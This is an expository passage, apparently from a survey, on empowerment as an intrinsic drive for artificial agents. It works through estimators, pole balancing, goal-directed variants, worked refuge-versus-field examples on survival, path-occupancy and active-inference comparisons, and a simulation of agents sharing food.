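In the earlier example of the lamp with two working buttons, each pressed half the time, the entropy of the action is 1 bit. A trained decoder identifies the button with certainty from the change in the lamp, so q is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the bound is 1 bit, which is the true value. A decoder that has learned nothing gives each button a probability of 1/2, so the logarithm is −1 and the bound is 0, even though both buttons work.

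Three more networks complete the system. One converts the image into a compact description of the state. Another, the source, learns how often to try each action sequence, which corresponds to the distribution p(a) in the definition of channel capacity. The last learns a single number ψ(s) for each state, from which the empowerment estimate follows directly. Training the source and ψ together means reducing the squared difference between

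β ln q(a|s′, s) and ln h(a|s) + ψ(s)

where h(a|s) is the probability the source gives to sequence a, and β is a constant that keeps the optimization stable. The estimated empowerment is ψ(s)/β. Suppose β is 1 and a state offers eight sequences that the decoder can identify with certainty. The left side is 0 for each of them. The source's probabilities must add up to 1, so each sequence gets 1/8, and ψ has to be ln 8, or 3 bits. A state with more recognizable sequences ends up with a larger ψ. After training, scoring a state takes one pass through a network instead of a search through all sequences.

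Mohamed and Rezende checked the estimates in worlds of at most 400 states, where the exact calculation is still possible. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00. Both methods gave the highest scores in the middle of a large room, at the center of a cross-shaped one and near the doors between two rooms. The researchers then tested worlds too large to enumerate. In one with a key that opened a door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In others, agents built walls against flowing lava or kept away from a predator.

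Nobody can check the estimates against exact values in these larger worlds. The gap between the bound and the true value may also differ from state to state, and an agent would then avoid some places only because its decoder is poor there. Although the system learns its scores from experience, without a model of the world, the greedy rule still requires a prediction of where each action leads. Mohamed and Rezende point out that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could instead use empowerment as its reward, which would also let the agent plan beyond its horizon.

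### Why the pole ends up upright

Neither method explains why a pole-balancing agent chooses the top. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, offer an explanation for the case where the agent is weak and the noise is small. Small pushes have nearly proportional effects, so one can summarize the system's response in a sensitivity matrix, which records how much each later state would change if the agent pushed slightly harder at each earlier moment. The matrix follows from the equations of motion by the chain rule of calculus. Empowerment is then

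E(x) = max ½ Σ log₂ (1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with the σᵢ adding up to P

Each i is an independent direction in which the agent can push the system, and ρᵢ is the gain from that push to the final state. The maximum is over all ways of dividing the total available power P among the directions, where σᵢ is the share that goes to direction i. If the system has only one such direction and P is 1, a gain of 3 gives 1 bit and a gain of 15 gives 2 bits. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore goes where the gain is highest, because small actions there lead to widely different futures.

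A pole has its highest gain at the top, where a push makes the most difference to its later position. Suppose a push sets a motionless, frictionless one-meter pole moving at 6 degrees per second. If the pole is upright, gravity pulls it further the same way, so it is 4.4 degrees from the top after half a second and about 22 degrees after a full second. If the pole hangs down, gravity pulls it back, and it never gets more than 1.9 degrees from the bottom.

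Tiomkin and colleagues tested the calculation on a simulated pole with a horizon of half a second and a motor limited to 1 newton-meter. The agent built up energy for about 13 seconds, reached the top and held the pole there with very small torques. The method also balanced a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum whose only motor is at the joint between the two links. Although the horizon was far shorter than the swing-up, the agent succeeded because empowerment rises fairly smoothly on the way to the top. Jung and colleagues could not say which properties a system needs for such a rise to be detectable from far away.

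The explanation depends on where the noise enters. The pole's instability amplifies the effects of both an early random gust and the agent's push, and if both grow equally, the agent's influence is no easier to detect than before. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore also assumed noise in the final observation, which the instability does not amplify. They regard this noise as essential for comparing states.

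Sensitive states need not be safe. Hanging is the pole's safest position because it takes no effort to maintain, yet the agent swings the pole upright, where a brief lapse in control is enough to make it fall. Jung and colleagues describe all their tasks as survival tasks, in which the agent tries to stay "alive". This fits the bicycle, for which a fall is final. But the swinging pole has no absorbing state, so an agent that drops it can swing it up again. Swinging the pole up is therefore evidence of a drive toward control, but little evidence of a drive to survive.

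The same work includes a small example with three states, one of which is absorbing, meaning that no action can leave it. From one of the other states, many of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the absorbing state, and an agent that chose sequences at random would have little influence over where it ended up. The starting state's empowerment is still 1 bit at every horizon from one step to five, because the agent can always bring about two distinguishable results. The maximization gives almost no weight to the extra fatal sequences, so the score doesn't measure how easily the agent could make a fatal mistake.

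### Why the agent stops looking around

A greedy agent moves to higher-scoring states until no neighboring state scores higher, and then it stays. It has no reason to move toward a better region that lies beyond a dip in the scores or beyond the horizon.

The learning agent that Jung and colleagues built did explore, but only because they added a separate term to its scores. They adjusted the empowerment of each predicted next state according to how uncertain the prediction was:

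adjusted score = E + u (log N − E)

Here N is the number of action sequences, so log N is the highest possible empowerment. The value of u runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain, so an action with a wholly unknown result gets the maximum score. As the model improves, u falls toward 0 and the agent goes back to maximizing plain empowerment. In the pole experiment this happened within the first episode, after the agent had visited only a small part of the possible states. That was enough to learn to balance the pole, but an agent that stopped exploring this early would miss anything useful in the states it hadn't visited.

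In a version of a standard taxi problem, Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a grid of 25 cells. Scores rose around a waiting passenger, because the action of picking someone up does nothing elsewhere. Jung and colleagues use the term gateways for such places, which open up states that the agent could not otherwise reach. The rise extended only two cells from the passenger, so an agent farther away would need a longer horizon or some other way to find the passenger.

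An agent can move more by sampling its actions from the action distribution that achieves the maximum. In a deterministic world, this makes every reachable end state equally likely, which is a good way to explore the surroundings. Mohamed and Rezende considered this but kept the greedy rule because sampled behavior varies a great deal.

Reinforcement learning offers a related option. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* derives a reward for each step from the same kind of decoder, now trained to guess single actions:

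r = log q(a|s, s′) − log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability with which the agent's policy chooses action a. The expected reward is a lower bound on the information that the agent's actual behavior sends to the next state, and that information in turn can't exceed the state's empowerment. An algorithm that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards can take the agent through poor states to reach better ones, which the greedy rule can't do.

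However, this reward measures something different from the original score. In a deterministic world where each action has its own result, the decoder is always right, so the first term is 0 and the reward is −log π(a|s). An agent that picks at random among four directions receives 2 bits per step, while one that always goes north receives nothing, although both have the same options. The agent therefore has to keep varying its actions to be rewarded, which conflicts with tasks that require precise and predictable movements.

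The reward also does not guarantee wide exploration. It depends on how varied the next state is given the agent's current state, so an agent can maximize it by moving around a small area with many states to switch between.

### When the goal is somewhere else

The agents balanced the pole upright without being told to, but an engineer would also have wanted it there. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if the task were to hold the pole at an oblique angle, even one that the motor could sustain. They consider such a task unnatural unless someone specifies it. But someone has to specify most useful tasks. For example, a tool shelf that an agent needs to reach may well be in the corner of a room, where empowerment is low.

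Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, propose to count only the options that are compatible with a goal. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s, carries out the action sequence a and behaves optimally afterwards. Their measure is

max over p(a) of I(A;S′|s), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄

so the agent may choose any distribution over action sequences as long as its average value is at least Q̄. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs only one change to calculate this. When it reweights a sequence, it adds μQ(s, a) to the quantity d(a), so valuable sequences gain probability as well as distinctive ones. The parameter μ sets the exchange rate between the two. At 0 the result is ordinary empowerment.

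This new score depends on how many sufficiently good options the agent has, not on how good they are, so maximizing it alone would not take the agent to its goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore define a separate policy. For each action, it adds the immediate reward, the value of the sequences available afterwards (multiplied by μ) and the information those sequences carry, and it takes the action with the highest total. If μ is very large, the agent behaves like an optimal reward maximizer.

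They tested the policy in grid worlds where each step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached the goal. In a 9-by-9 grid, average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits when the agent ignored the goal. It fell toward 0 as μ grew, because an agent that must take the shortest route usually has only one acceptable move. At μ = 0.25 the agent always reached the goal and passed through cells with high empowerment when it could.

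Low values of μ could also keep the agent from reaching its goal. In a larger grid, the shortest way to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have few options. At μ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance and stayed there. At 0.04 it went one cell further and stopped again, and at 0.17 it went through. But in another grid, with a shorter horizon, an agent with μ = 0.03 reached its goal by walking around the tunnel, so a designer can't tell from μ alone whether the agent will get there.

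Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as caution in case the goal changes. They tested this by moving the goal to a random cell a few steps after the start, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. The agent that had taken the more open route did no worse, and possibly slightly better, than the one that had gone straight for the first goal.

In another grid, the agent could choose between two goals. One lay behind cells with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, and the other behind cells where the agent had a 20 percent chance of slipping sideways. With μ at 10.2 the agent went through the slippery cells, and with μ at 6.7 it accepted the higher penalty to keep its movements reliable. In both cases it first followed a route that led toward both goals, and chose one only where the routes had to diverge.

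The repair gives up much of what made empowerment attractive, because it requires global knowledge that a local score was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone has to supply the reward function, and a program has to calculate the optimal value of every state before the agent can begin. The experiments also covered only grid worlds in which the agent always knew its exact state. In an earlier attempt, Catenacci Volpi and Polani recalculated the values to match the agent's new behavior, but the results oscillated without settling.

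### Control without knowledge

Csaky (2026) argues in *Prediction and Empowerment* that an agent's knowledge and its empowerment can vary independently, even though the agent needs good predictions to calculate its empowerment. The paper is a working draft by a single author, who discloses using a language model to propose theorems and draft proofs, but its central constructions are simple. An agent that can only watch may identify every hidden fact about its world while having no empowerment, and an agent with a set of switches may have arbitrarily high empowerment while learning nothing about anything else. An agent can also make its predictions perfect by overwriting whatever it was supposed to predict, just as someone can be sure of a wall's color by painting it white without learning what color it was before.

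Csaky also asks how much is lost by maximizing one objective when the real goal is another. If both objectives range from 0 to 1, the loss can be as large as the amount by which their difference varies across all the policies the agent could choose. Close agreement at the policy the agent ends up with therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss. Finding high empowerment and accurate prediction together in one trained agent, for example, doesn't establish that training for empowerment will produce accurate prediction.

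In one of the paper's small benchmarks, an agent could either learn a hidden 4-bit quantity that mattered for a later task or take control of an unrelated 8-bit one. The empowerment maximizer took control of the 8-bit quantity and then succeeded at the later task 6.2 percent of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. The program computed the best policy exactly, so the failure came from the objective, not from a poor search.

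Csaky's alternative succeeded every time. It counts control over a factor only if changing that factor would improve the agent's later evidence about the hidden quantity or affect its later reward. Csaky designed the benchmarks, which are tiny worlds with known rules, to bring out the failures his theory predicts. Learned versions would need reliable estimates of relevance, which nobody has yet demonstrated for this method. Someone also has to decide which hidden quantities matter, which Csaky calls a normative choice.

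## Why losing control stands in for dying, and where it does not

An empowerment maximizer avoids death because being dead scores 0 bits. Once the agent is dead, every action leads to the same reading, the one that stands for being dead, so all the rows in the table of probabilities behind the score are identical. The programmer doesn't have to add a penalty for dying.

A dead agent has zero empowerment, the lowest possible score, so an empowerment maximizer never scores death above any other state. An agent that loses a point of reward at every step, by contrast, can score death above staying alive. But an empowerment maximizer scores death the same as being alive and powerless. An agent that dies loses only the score it would otherwise have had, so one with few options left has little reason to be careful.

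### A refuge and a field

Suppose an agent has to choose between two places and can't leave the one it chooses. In the refuge, it can move between two spots, and nothing threatens it. In the field, it can reach any of eight spots in one step, but it has a 10 percent chance of being killed at every step, wherever it goes. Its sensor reports its spot or, after its death, a single reading that means "dead".

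The refuge has two reachable readings, so it scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Without the danger, the field would score log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Death acts on the field like a fault that erases some messages. Nine times in ten, the reading shows exactly which action the agent took. One time in ten, it shows only that the agent died, which could have happened after any action. Information theorists call such a link an erasure channel, and its capacity is the share of messages that get through, times the capacity it would have without erasures:

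E(field) = (1 − 0.1) × log₂ 8 = 2.7 bits

The entropy formulas give the same result. If the agent takes the eight actions equally often, the reading has an entropy of 3.17 bits. Knowing the action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, all of it about whether the agent survives. The difference is 2.7 bits.

An agent that looks one step ahead therefore goes into the field. There it has about an even chance of dying within seven steps, and its chance of surviving 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. In the refuge it would certainly survive. The agent prefers the refuge only if the risk in the field exceeds two thirds per step, because at two thirds the field's value falls to (1 − ⅔) × 3 = 1 bit, the same as the refuge's.

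Danger on the way to the field has a similar effect, since death adds 0 to the average that the greedy rule compares. If the path were dangerous, the agent would accept up to a 63 percent chance of dying on it, because a 37 percent chance of 2.7 bits still averages 1 bit.

When the agent's actions can't affect whether it dies, the score is the probability of surviving to the horizon multiplied by the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results a living agent can produce. A large enough gain in options can therefore make up for any risk short of certain death. Squaring the number of options doubles the logarithm, which makes up for halving the chance of survival. A field with 64 spots and a 55 percent risk of death per step also scores 2.7 bits.

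### Survival defined without options

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined survival as keeping certain quantities, which he called the essential variables, within their limits. His definition doesn't mention options. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later developed viability theory, which studies how a system can keep satisfying constraints of this kind.

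Let K be the set of all states in which the essential variables are within their limits. The viability kernel is the part of K from which the agent can stay in K for ever:

Viab(K) = {x in K : some way of acting keeps every later state in K}

In a small world without chance, one can find the kernel by elimination. One first removes every state from which all actions lead out of K. This may leave other states without a safe next move, so one removes those too and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose an agent uses one unit of energy per step, has three units left and is five steps from the nearest food. It is alive and within its limits, but it is outside the kernel because it will run out of energy before it can reach food.

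When outcomes depend on chance, one can instead rank states by the highest probability of staying in K for the next T steps. That probability is 1 in the refuge and 0.9ᵀ in the field, so this ranking puts the refuge first for every T, while one-step empowerment puts it second.

In a deterministic world where death has only one reading, the two measures are firmly connected. A positive score at a horizon of n steps requires at least two reachable readings. Only one of them can be "dead", so at least one sequence of actions keeps the agent alive for n steps. An agent that will die within n steps whatever it does therefore scores 0. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent that is safe but unable to change anything also scores 0.

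Even where the guarantee holds, the score doesn't measure safety, because choosing to die counts as an option. A burrow with a single spot, where the agent is safe but can do nothing, scores 0 bits. If the agent can jump off a cliff beside the burrow, its actions have two distinguishable results, staying and dying, and the score rises to 1 bit, the same as in the refuge. The agent would not jump, because its score would then be 0, but it would prefer the burrow with the cliff to the one without.

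When outcomes depend partly on chance, the two rankings agree if every state offers a living agent the same number of distinguishable results, because then only the probability of survival varies. They also tend to agree where danger takes away options before it kills. The further the simulated bicycle leans, for example, the fewer sequences of actions keep it up, and past a certain point none does. In the field, by contrast, the danger removes no options until it kills.

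### Alive without control

Some organisms survive by giving up control. When food runs out, certain bacteria turn into spores, which have almost no metabolism and can withstand years of heat and drought. A spore can't act on its surroundings, so its empowerment is 0 over any period it spends dormant. An empowerment maximizer that looked ahead only a few hours would never choose this state, although it may be the only way to survive.

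This preference can be extreme. The burrow without the cliff scores 0 bits, so the agent prefers the field unless death there is certain. Even with a 99 percent chance of death at every step, the field scores 0.03 bits, and the agent would choose it over the completely safe burrow.

A patient under general anesthesia neither acts nor perceives. During a three-hour operation, the patient's empowerment over the next few minutes is 0, so an agent that maximized empowerment over such a short horizon would refuse the operation even if it would save the agent's life. Over a horizon of a day, empowerment is high because it includes everything the patient can do after waking up. A long horizon can therefore correct for a temporary loss of control, such as anesthesia or, over a much longer time, the dormancy of a spore.

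A longer horizon can't correct for a permanent loss of control. A person who is completely paralyzed may be conscious and live for years on a ventilator, but their empowerment, measured through their muscles, is 0 at every horizon. Someone who can still move their eyes up and down can answer yes or no, which sends 1 bit per answer. A device that translated their brain signals into letters would raise their empowerment further without necessarily prolonging their life. Empowerment also depends on what counts as an action. If imagining a face is an action, and seeing it in the mind's eye is a perception, even a completely paralyzed person has some empowerment.

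### In control but doomed

The opposite mismatch arises when an agent has many options but will soon die. Suppose that nothing in the field attacks the agent, but the food there lasts for 30 steps and there is no way to get more. An agent with a five-step horizon scores the field at 3 bits, as it would if the food never ran out, and chooses it over the refuge. The score stays at 3 bits until step 25. It then drops to 0 because every sequence of actions ends in death within the horizon, but by then it is too late for the agent to save itself.

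Giving the agent a food gauge wouldn't help. If the food runs down by the same amount whatever the agent does, the reading carries no information about its actions and adds nothing to the score. If some actions used more food than others, the gauge would matter, but it could do harm. Reaching the same spot with a full store or a half-empty one would count as two distinguishable results instead of one, so the ability to waste food would count as an option.

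In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues ran a five-step empowerment maximizer in a world of four rooms with food in the corners. The agent lost energy at every step and could not move once it ran out. It preferred the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, but went to the food whenever its energy was low. Nobody had programmed it to value food, but its horizon was long enough for starvation to lower its score while food was still within reach.

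In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested what happens when the food may be gone. Their agent lived on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. It could store up to 30 units of energy, used one per step and gained 15 from a meal. At each step, a full source had a 20 percent chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20 percent chance of refilling. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it.

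The empowerment maximizer again had a five-step horizon. It went to one food source and stayed nearby, exploring little. The other source was eight steps from the first, so the agent couldn't take it into account while at the first. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that a ten-step horizon would have reached it, but they didn't run that version because it takes far more computation. They report similar behavior in a variant where the agent's visits can use up the food. But the parameters they list give a full source the same 20 percent chance of emptying with or without a visit, so this variant adds little evidence.

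### What the horizon and the sensors can change

A longer horizon does eventually send the agent to the refuge. In the original field with eight spots, the score falls as the horizon grows, because the agent is less and less likely to be alive at the end of it. A larger field behaves differently. Suppose it has 64 spots, of which the agent can reach eight in one step and all 64 in two or more:

| Horizon (steps) | Chance of surviving that long in the field | Refuge | Field with 8 spots | Field with 64 spots |
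|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 bit | 2.70 bits | 2.70 bits |
| 2 | 81% | 1 bit | 2.43 bits | 4.86 bits |
| 5 | 59% | 1 bit | 1.77 bits | 3.54 bits |
| 10 | 35% | 1 bit | 1.05 bits | 2.09 bits |
| 11 | 31% | 1 bit | 0.94 bits | 1.88 bits |
| 18 | 15% | 1 bit | 0.90 ÷ 2 = 0.45 bits | 0.90 bits |

The refuge scores higher than the small field when the agent looks at least 11 steps ahead, and higher than the large field when it looks at least 18 steps ahead. Looking two steps ahead instead of one makes the large field more attractive, because the number of reachable spots grows faster than the danger. An agent that extended its horizon one step at a time and stopped early would become more confident in the wrong choice.

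How far ahead the agent must look depends on the risk. With eight spots, the refuge beats the field only when the agent looks at least about 1.1/δ steps ahead, where δ is the risk of death per step. At a risk of 1 percent, that is 110 steps. This horizon is slightly longer than the agent's average survival time in the field, which is 100 steps at a risk of 1 percent and 10 steps at 10 percent. Small risks are the hardest to take into account because they require the longest horizons and therefore the most computation.

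Changing the sensor can reverse the agent's decision. If the sensor reports only which half of the field the agent is in, the field has two distinguishable results and scores 0.9 bits, less than the refuge. If it reports the agent's spot and which of two directions the agent chose to face, the field has 16 results and scores 3.6 bits, while the refuge rises only to 2 bits. A designer can therefore make the agent choose safely by giving it a coarse enough sensor. But to pick the right sensor, the designer must already know which place is safe, and could simply tell the agent to go there.

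### Naming what must be kept

If bodily damage is one of the essential variables, a homeostatic drive sends the agent to the refuge, however many spots the field has. It also allows the agent to stay in the burrow, be anesthetized or go dormant, since none of these pushes an essential variable outside its limits. But if the designer lists only food and the field has more of it, the agent goes to the field and dies from a danger the designer did not list.

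Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, allows a designer to express such a drive as a preference. The agent has a probability distribution P over the states it prefers to be in, and it chooses actions whose predicted results match that distribution. In the experiment with two food sources, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave every combination of position and energy the same preferred probability, except those with zero energy, which got a low one. Their agent then minimized the sum of two quantities, one for risk and one for ambiguity. Ambiguity measures how little the agent expects its observations to reveal about hidden facts, such as whether there is food. Risk measures how far the predicted states differ from the preferred ones:

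risk = Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/P(s)]

The agent knows its own position in both the refuge and the field, so ambiguity does not affect the choice. Over a single step, the refuge has the lower risk only if the agent's preferred probability for each living spot is more than about 26 times its preferred probability for being dead. If it is only 10 times, the agent still goes to the field. The formula counts the field's unpredictable outcome in its favor, and the preference against death has to be strong enough to outweigh this. The drive therefore includes a concern for survival, but the designer sets the strength of that concern.

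In the experiment, the active inference agent also settled near one food source and survived for a long time. A parameter controlled how strictly it followed its best option. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised this parameter from 0.5 to 10, the agent survived longer but moved around less. At 0.5, its visits were as varied as if it had divided its time evenly among 15 of the 25 cells, and at 10, between two.

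### Occupying future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose a drive that lists no variables and sets no preferences. They call it the maximum occupancy principle. An agent should keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, over its whole future and not just up to a horizon. The value of a state s is

V(s) = the expected sum over t of γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

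Here γ is the discount factor, H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much the action term and the next-state term count. In most of the experiments β was 0, so only the variety of actions mattered. Death is a state in which the only action, forever, is "stay". The agent avoids it because it adds no more entropy to the sum.

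With α at 1 and β at 0, the agent in the refuge collects 1 bit per step forever, for a total value of 1/(1 − γ). In the field it collects 3 bits per step while it is alive, for a total value of 3/(1 − 0.9γ). At γ = 0.9, the refuge is worth 10 bits and the field 15.8, so the agent chooses the field. At γ = 0.99, the refuge is worth 100 bits and the field 27.5, so it chooses the refuge. The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.952, which corresponds to looking ahead about 21 steps. The field can never be worth more than 30 bits, because the agent survives there for an average of 10 steps, but the value of the refuge grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

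Summing over time accounts for most of the difference from greedy empowerment maximization. An agent that received its one-step empowerment as a reward at each step and maximized the discounted total would choose the refuge once γ exceeded 0.944, almost the same threshold. Neither agent would choose the burrow, which is worth 0 for any γ. Summing over time therefore helps with distant dangers, but it gives no value to being alive without control.

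Also counting the variety of states makes the field more attractive. With β at 1, the uncertainty about whether the agent will die adds 0.47 bits per step in the field, and the agent chooses the refuge only if γ is above 0.961. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of a pole on a cart, where the agent's pushes sometimes failed on one half of the track. Agents that valued uncertain transitions spent more time on the unreliable half, and at some settings this significantly shortened their lives.

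Another experiment put a simulated path-occupying mouse in a grid with a cat, one food source and a home the cat couldn't enter. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then reached the unguarded food, going clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, and risked being caught when it was close to starving. A second mouse, which received a reward of 1 for every step it was alive, made about 90 percent of its circuits clockwise and spent more time near the food.

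This shows that a drive for varied behavior can lead a mouse to stay alive, but not that it works better than a reward for being alive. The researchers added random actions to the second mouse, which had that reward, until its average lifetime matched the first mouse's. Without the random actions, a mouse that maximizes its reward for being alive will by definition do at least as well on discounted survival as any other.

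Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the path-occupying agent with the active inference agent at a setting where the two lived about equally long and acted with similar randomness. The path-occupying agent traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active inference agent. The path-occupying agent roamed widely when its energy was above about 15 units and headed for food when it was lower.

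### A physical version of the idea

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) had already proposed a similar idea in physics. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, they suggested that a physical system can experience a force that pushes it toward states with more varied futures over a fixed period. The paper reports that such a force makes tool use and social cooperation emerge in simple physical systems.

Unlike empowerment, the force responds to all variety in the future, whatever causes it. If a strong wind in the field blew the agent to a random spot at every step, its future would be as varied as before, but its empowerment would be 0.

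*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains the principle by counting paths. It treats all available future paths as equally probable, so the system moves to a neighboring state with a probability proportional to the number of paths that start there. In the example, this rule makes the agent reckless. Over five steps, there are 32 paths through the refuge and 32,768 through the field that keep the agent alive throughout, so it enters the field more than 99.9 percent of the time. Looking further ahead strengthens this preference, because counting ignores how likely each path is. Entropy weights each path by its probability instead. By that measure, an agent that moves at random has a more varied future in the refuge than in the field over 31 or more steps.

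Kappen (2013) objected in *Comment* that the force often vanishes. If the same random disturbance acts on a system at every step and in every place, each step adds the same amount of entropy. All starting points then have equally varied futures, so the force is zero. This applies when time advances in steps. Kappen argued that in continuous time the result depends on a quantity that the proposal leaves unspecified. The objection doesn't affect the refuge and the field, where the number of moves and the danger differ from place to place, but it does show that some starting points have more varied futures than others only because of such differences.

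Salge and colleagues saw the proposal as a possible physical forerunner of empowerment, defined without reference to an agent. That would require deriving a principle of maximum entropy production from basic physics, and they noted that attempts to do this had so far failed.

### Variety under a constraint

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, active inference and path occupancy each maximize some kind of variety subject to a constraint. An empowerment maximizer seeks varied results that its actions control. An active inference agent seeks varied states that fit what it prefers or expects. Kiefer cites an earlier result that active inference reduces to empowerment maximization when all courses of action are equally risky. The refuge and the field differ in risk, so the two drives can lead to different choices between them.

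Kiefer finds a hidden constraint in the path occupancy experiments, which model death as a state in which nothing varies any more. Real death is more like the opposite, because the boundary between the organism and its surroundings breaks down, its matter scatters, and the number of possible arrangements goes up. Kiefer concludes that death ought to attract an agent that simply maximizes variety. It avoids death in the experiments only because the designer has already separated the agent, which has actions, from everything else.

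The objection holds in the example if β is 1 and a dead agent's decay adds more than 1 bit of uncertainty at every step. The field then leads to a more varied future than the refuge because it kills the agent, and a sufficiently patient agent will choose it. Patience protected the agent when a dead agent's future had no variety, but here it leads to death. The objection has less force when β is 0, as in most of the experiments, because dead matter has no actions to vary. But the formula then depends entirely on the distinction that Kiefer says it takes for granted.

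In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated active inference into how an agent updates its beliefs, how it chooses actions and what quantity it tries to optimize. They found that empowerment, among other drives, could replace the usual quantity while the rest stayed largely intact. An agent that perceives and plans as active inference describes therefore need not have a built-in preference for staying alive.

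### Empowerment per joule

None of these calculations charges the agent for the energy it uses, although living things must spend energy just to continue existing. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring empowerment per joule:

η = the largest value of I(A;O) / E[c(A)], over all distributions of action sequences

where I(A;O) is the information that the actions send to the later observation O, and E[c(A)] is the average energy the actions cost.

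Suppose that each step takes 1 joule in the refuge and 5 joules in the field, where the spots are farther apart. The refuge then gives 1 bit per joule and the field 0.54, so the refuge ranks higher at a horizon of one step. But if the agent also uses 10 joules per step to keep its body running, the refuge gives 0.09 bits per joule and the field 0.18. The ranking reverses, although neither place has changed. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting the energy needed to exist separately from the extra energy needed for control.

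Actions that use no energy cause a further problem. Suppose staying in the refuge uses no energy and moving to the other spot uses 1 joule. An agent that moves half the time sends 1 bit per step for half a joule, or 2 bits per joule. One that moves once in a hundred steps sends only 0.08 bits per step but gets 8 bits per joule. The ratio keeps growing as the agent moves less, so the most efficient agent by this standard would be one that almost never moved.

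To avoid this, Takahashi and Hayashi prefer to report a curve that gives the highest empowerment available for each energy budget. In the refuge, when waiting uses no energy, a budget of 0.5 joules per step gives 1 bit of empowerment, and 0.1 joules gives 0.47 bits. The curve could also describe an agent that has to make a limited store of energy last.

They propose the measure for comparing machines, not as a drive. Its value depends on the horizon, the precision of the sensors and which energy uses are counted, so it can only compare systems tested under the same conventions. They give no measured value for any robot. Their reference point is the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which at room temperature corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far beyond any existing hardware.

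## What simulations and studies of people have found

Several researchers have placed empowerment maximizers in simulated worlds where the agents can die. A dead agent in these worlds can no longer affect anything, so avoiding death is partly built in. How the agents stay alive, and when they fail to, is more informative.

### Three agents and one food supply

Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three identical agents that share one store of food. An agent is satisfied, needy or dead. On its turn it either eats, which takes two units from the store and leaves it satisfied, or idles. If it idles or finds too little food, a satisfied agent becomes needy and a needy agent dies. All three start needy, so each has to eat in the first round and at least every second round after that. The store holds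 up to 12 units and grows by a fixed amount at every turn. An agent perceives its own condition and how much food is left, but not the other agents.

To calculate its empowerment, an agent has to predict how much food the others will leave. It first works out the result of its own action as if it were alone, then corrects for its rivals. Guckelsberger and Polani had each agent start by assuming that its rivals were either greedy, eating at every turn, or parsimonious, eating only as often as they must. The agent represents a parsimonious rival as having an equal chance of eating or idling. After a wrong prediction, it shifts the probabilities by 0.1 toward what happened. The learning is deliberately slow so that the starting assumption keeps its influence over a run of eight rounds.

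Scarcity is the share of food missing, compared with the 48 units that three greedy agents would eat in eight rounds. The agents behaved differently depending on the scarcity and on what they expected of their rivals:

| Scarcity | Agent expects greedy rivals | Agent expects parsimonious rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (enough for everyone) | Eats constantly and prefers a low store | Similar, but has no clear preference when the store is high |
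| 0.25 (enough if everyone rations) | Prefers a high store | Eats when the store is high, saves when it is low |
| 0.75 (12 units at the start, no growth) | Often has no preference between eating and dying | Rations from the start if its horizon is longer than three rounds |

The preference for a low store in times of plenty follows from the definition of empowerment. When growth replaces every meal, the store rises if the agent idles and never falls. An agent that starts with a low store can therefore steer it to many different levels, while one that starts near the limit can reach only a few. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because an agent that underestimates how much its rivals eat may find nothing left. At a scarcity of 0.25, two greedy rivals take four units per round and only three grow back. The store then falls whatever the agent does, so a high store leaves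 the most levels to pass through.

At a scarcity of 0.75, empowerment maximization can fail to keep an agent alive. Suppose the store holds six units and a needy agent with a one-round horizon expects its rivals to be greedy. If it eats, the rivals finish the rest. The agent is then satisfied, but it will be in need a round later whatever it does, so its empowerment is 0. If it idles, it dies, and its empowerment is also 0, so it has no reason to prefer eating. Guckelsberger and Polani found this "suicidal behaviour" for stores of fewer than seven units.

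Ways of dying counted as options here too. With plenty of food and a horizon of one round, the agent had no preference between being satisfied and being in need, because both states scored 1 bit. A satisfied agent could stay satisfied or become needy, and a needy agent could eat or die. At a horizon of four rounds, the highest score with greedy rivals and no scarcity was 3 bits, or eight distinguishable readings. For a satisfied agent with two units of food in the store, these can be listed from the rules. In three of the eight the agent is dead, and those three differ only in how much food remains.

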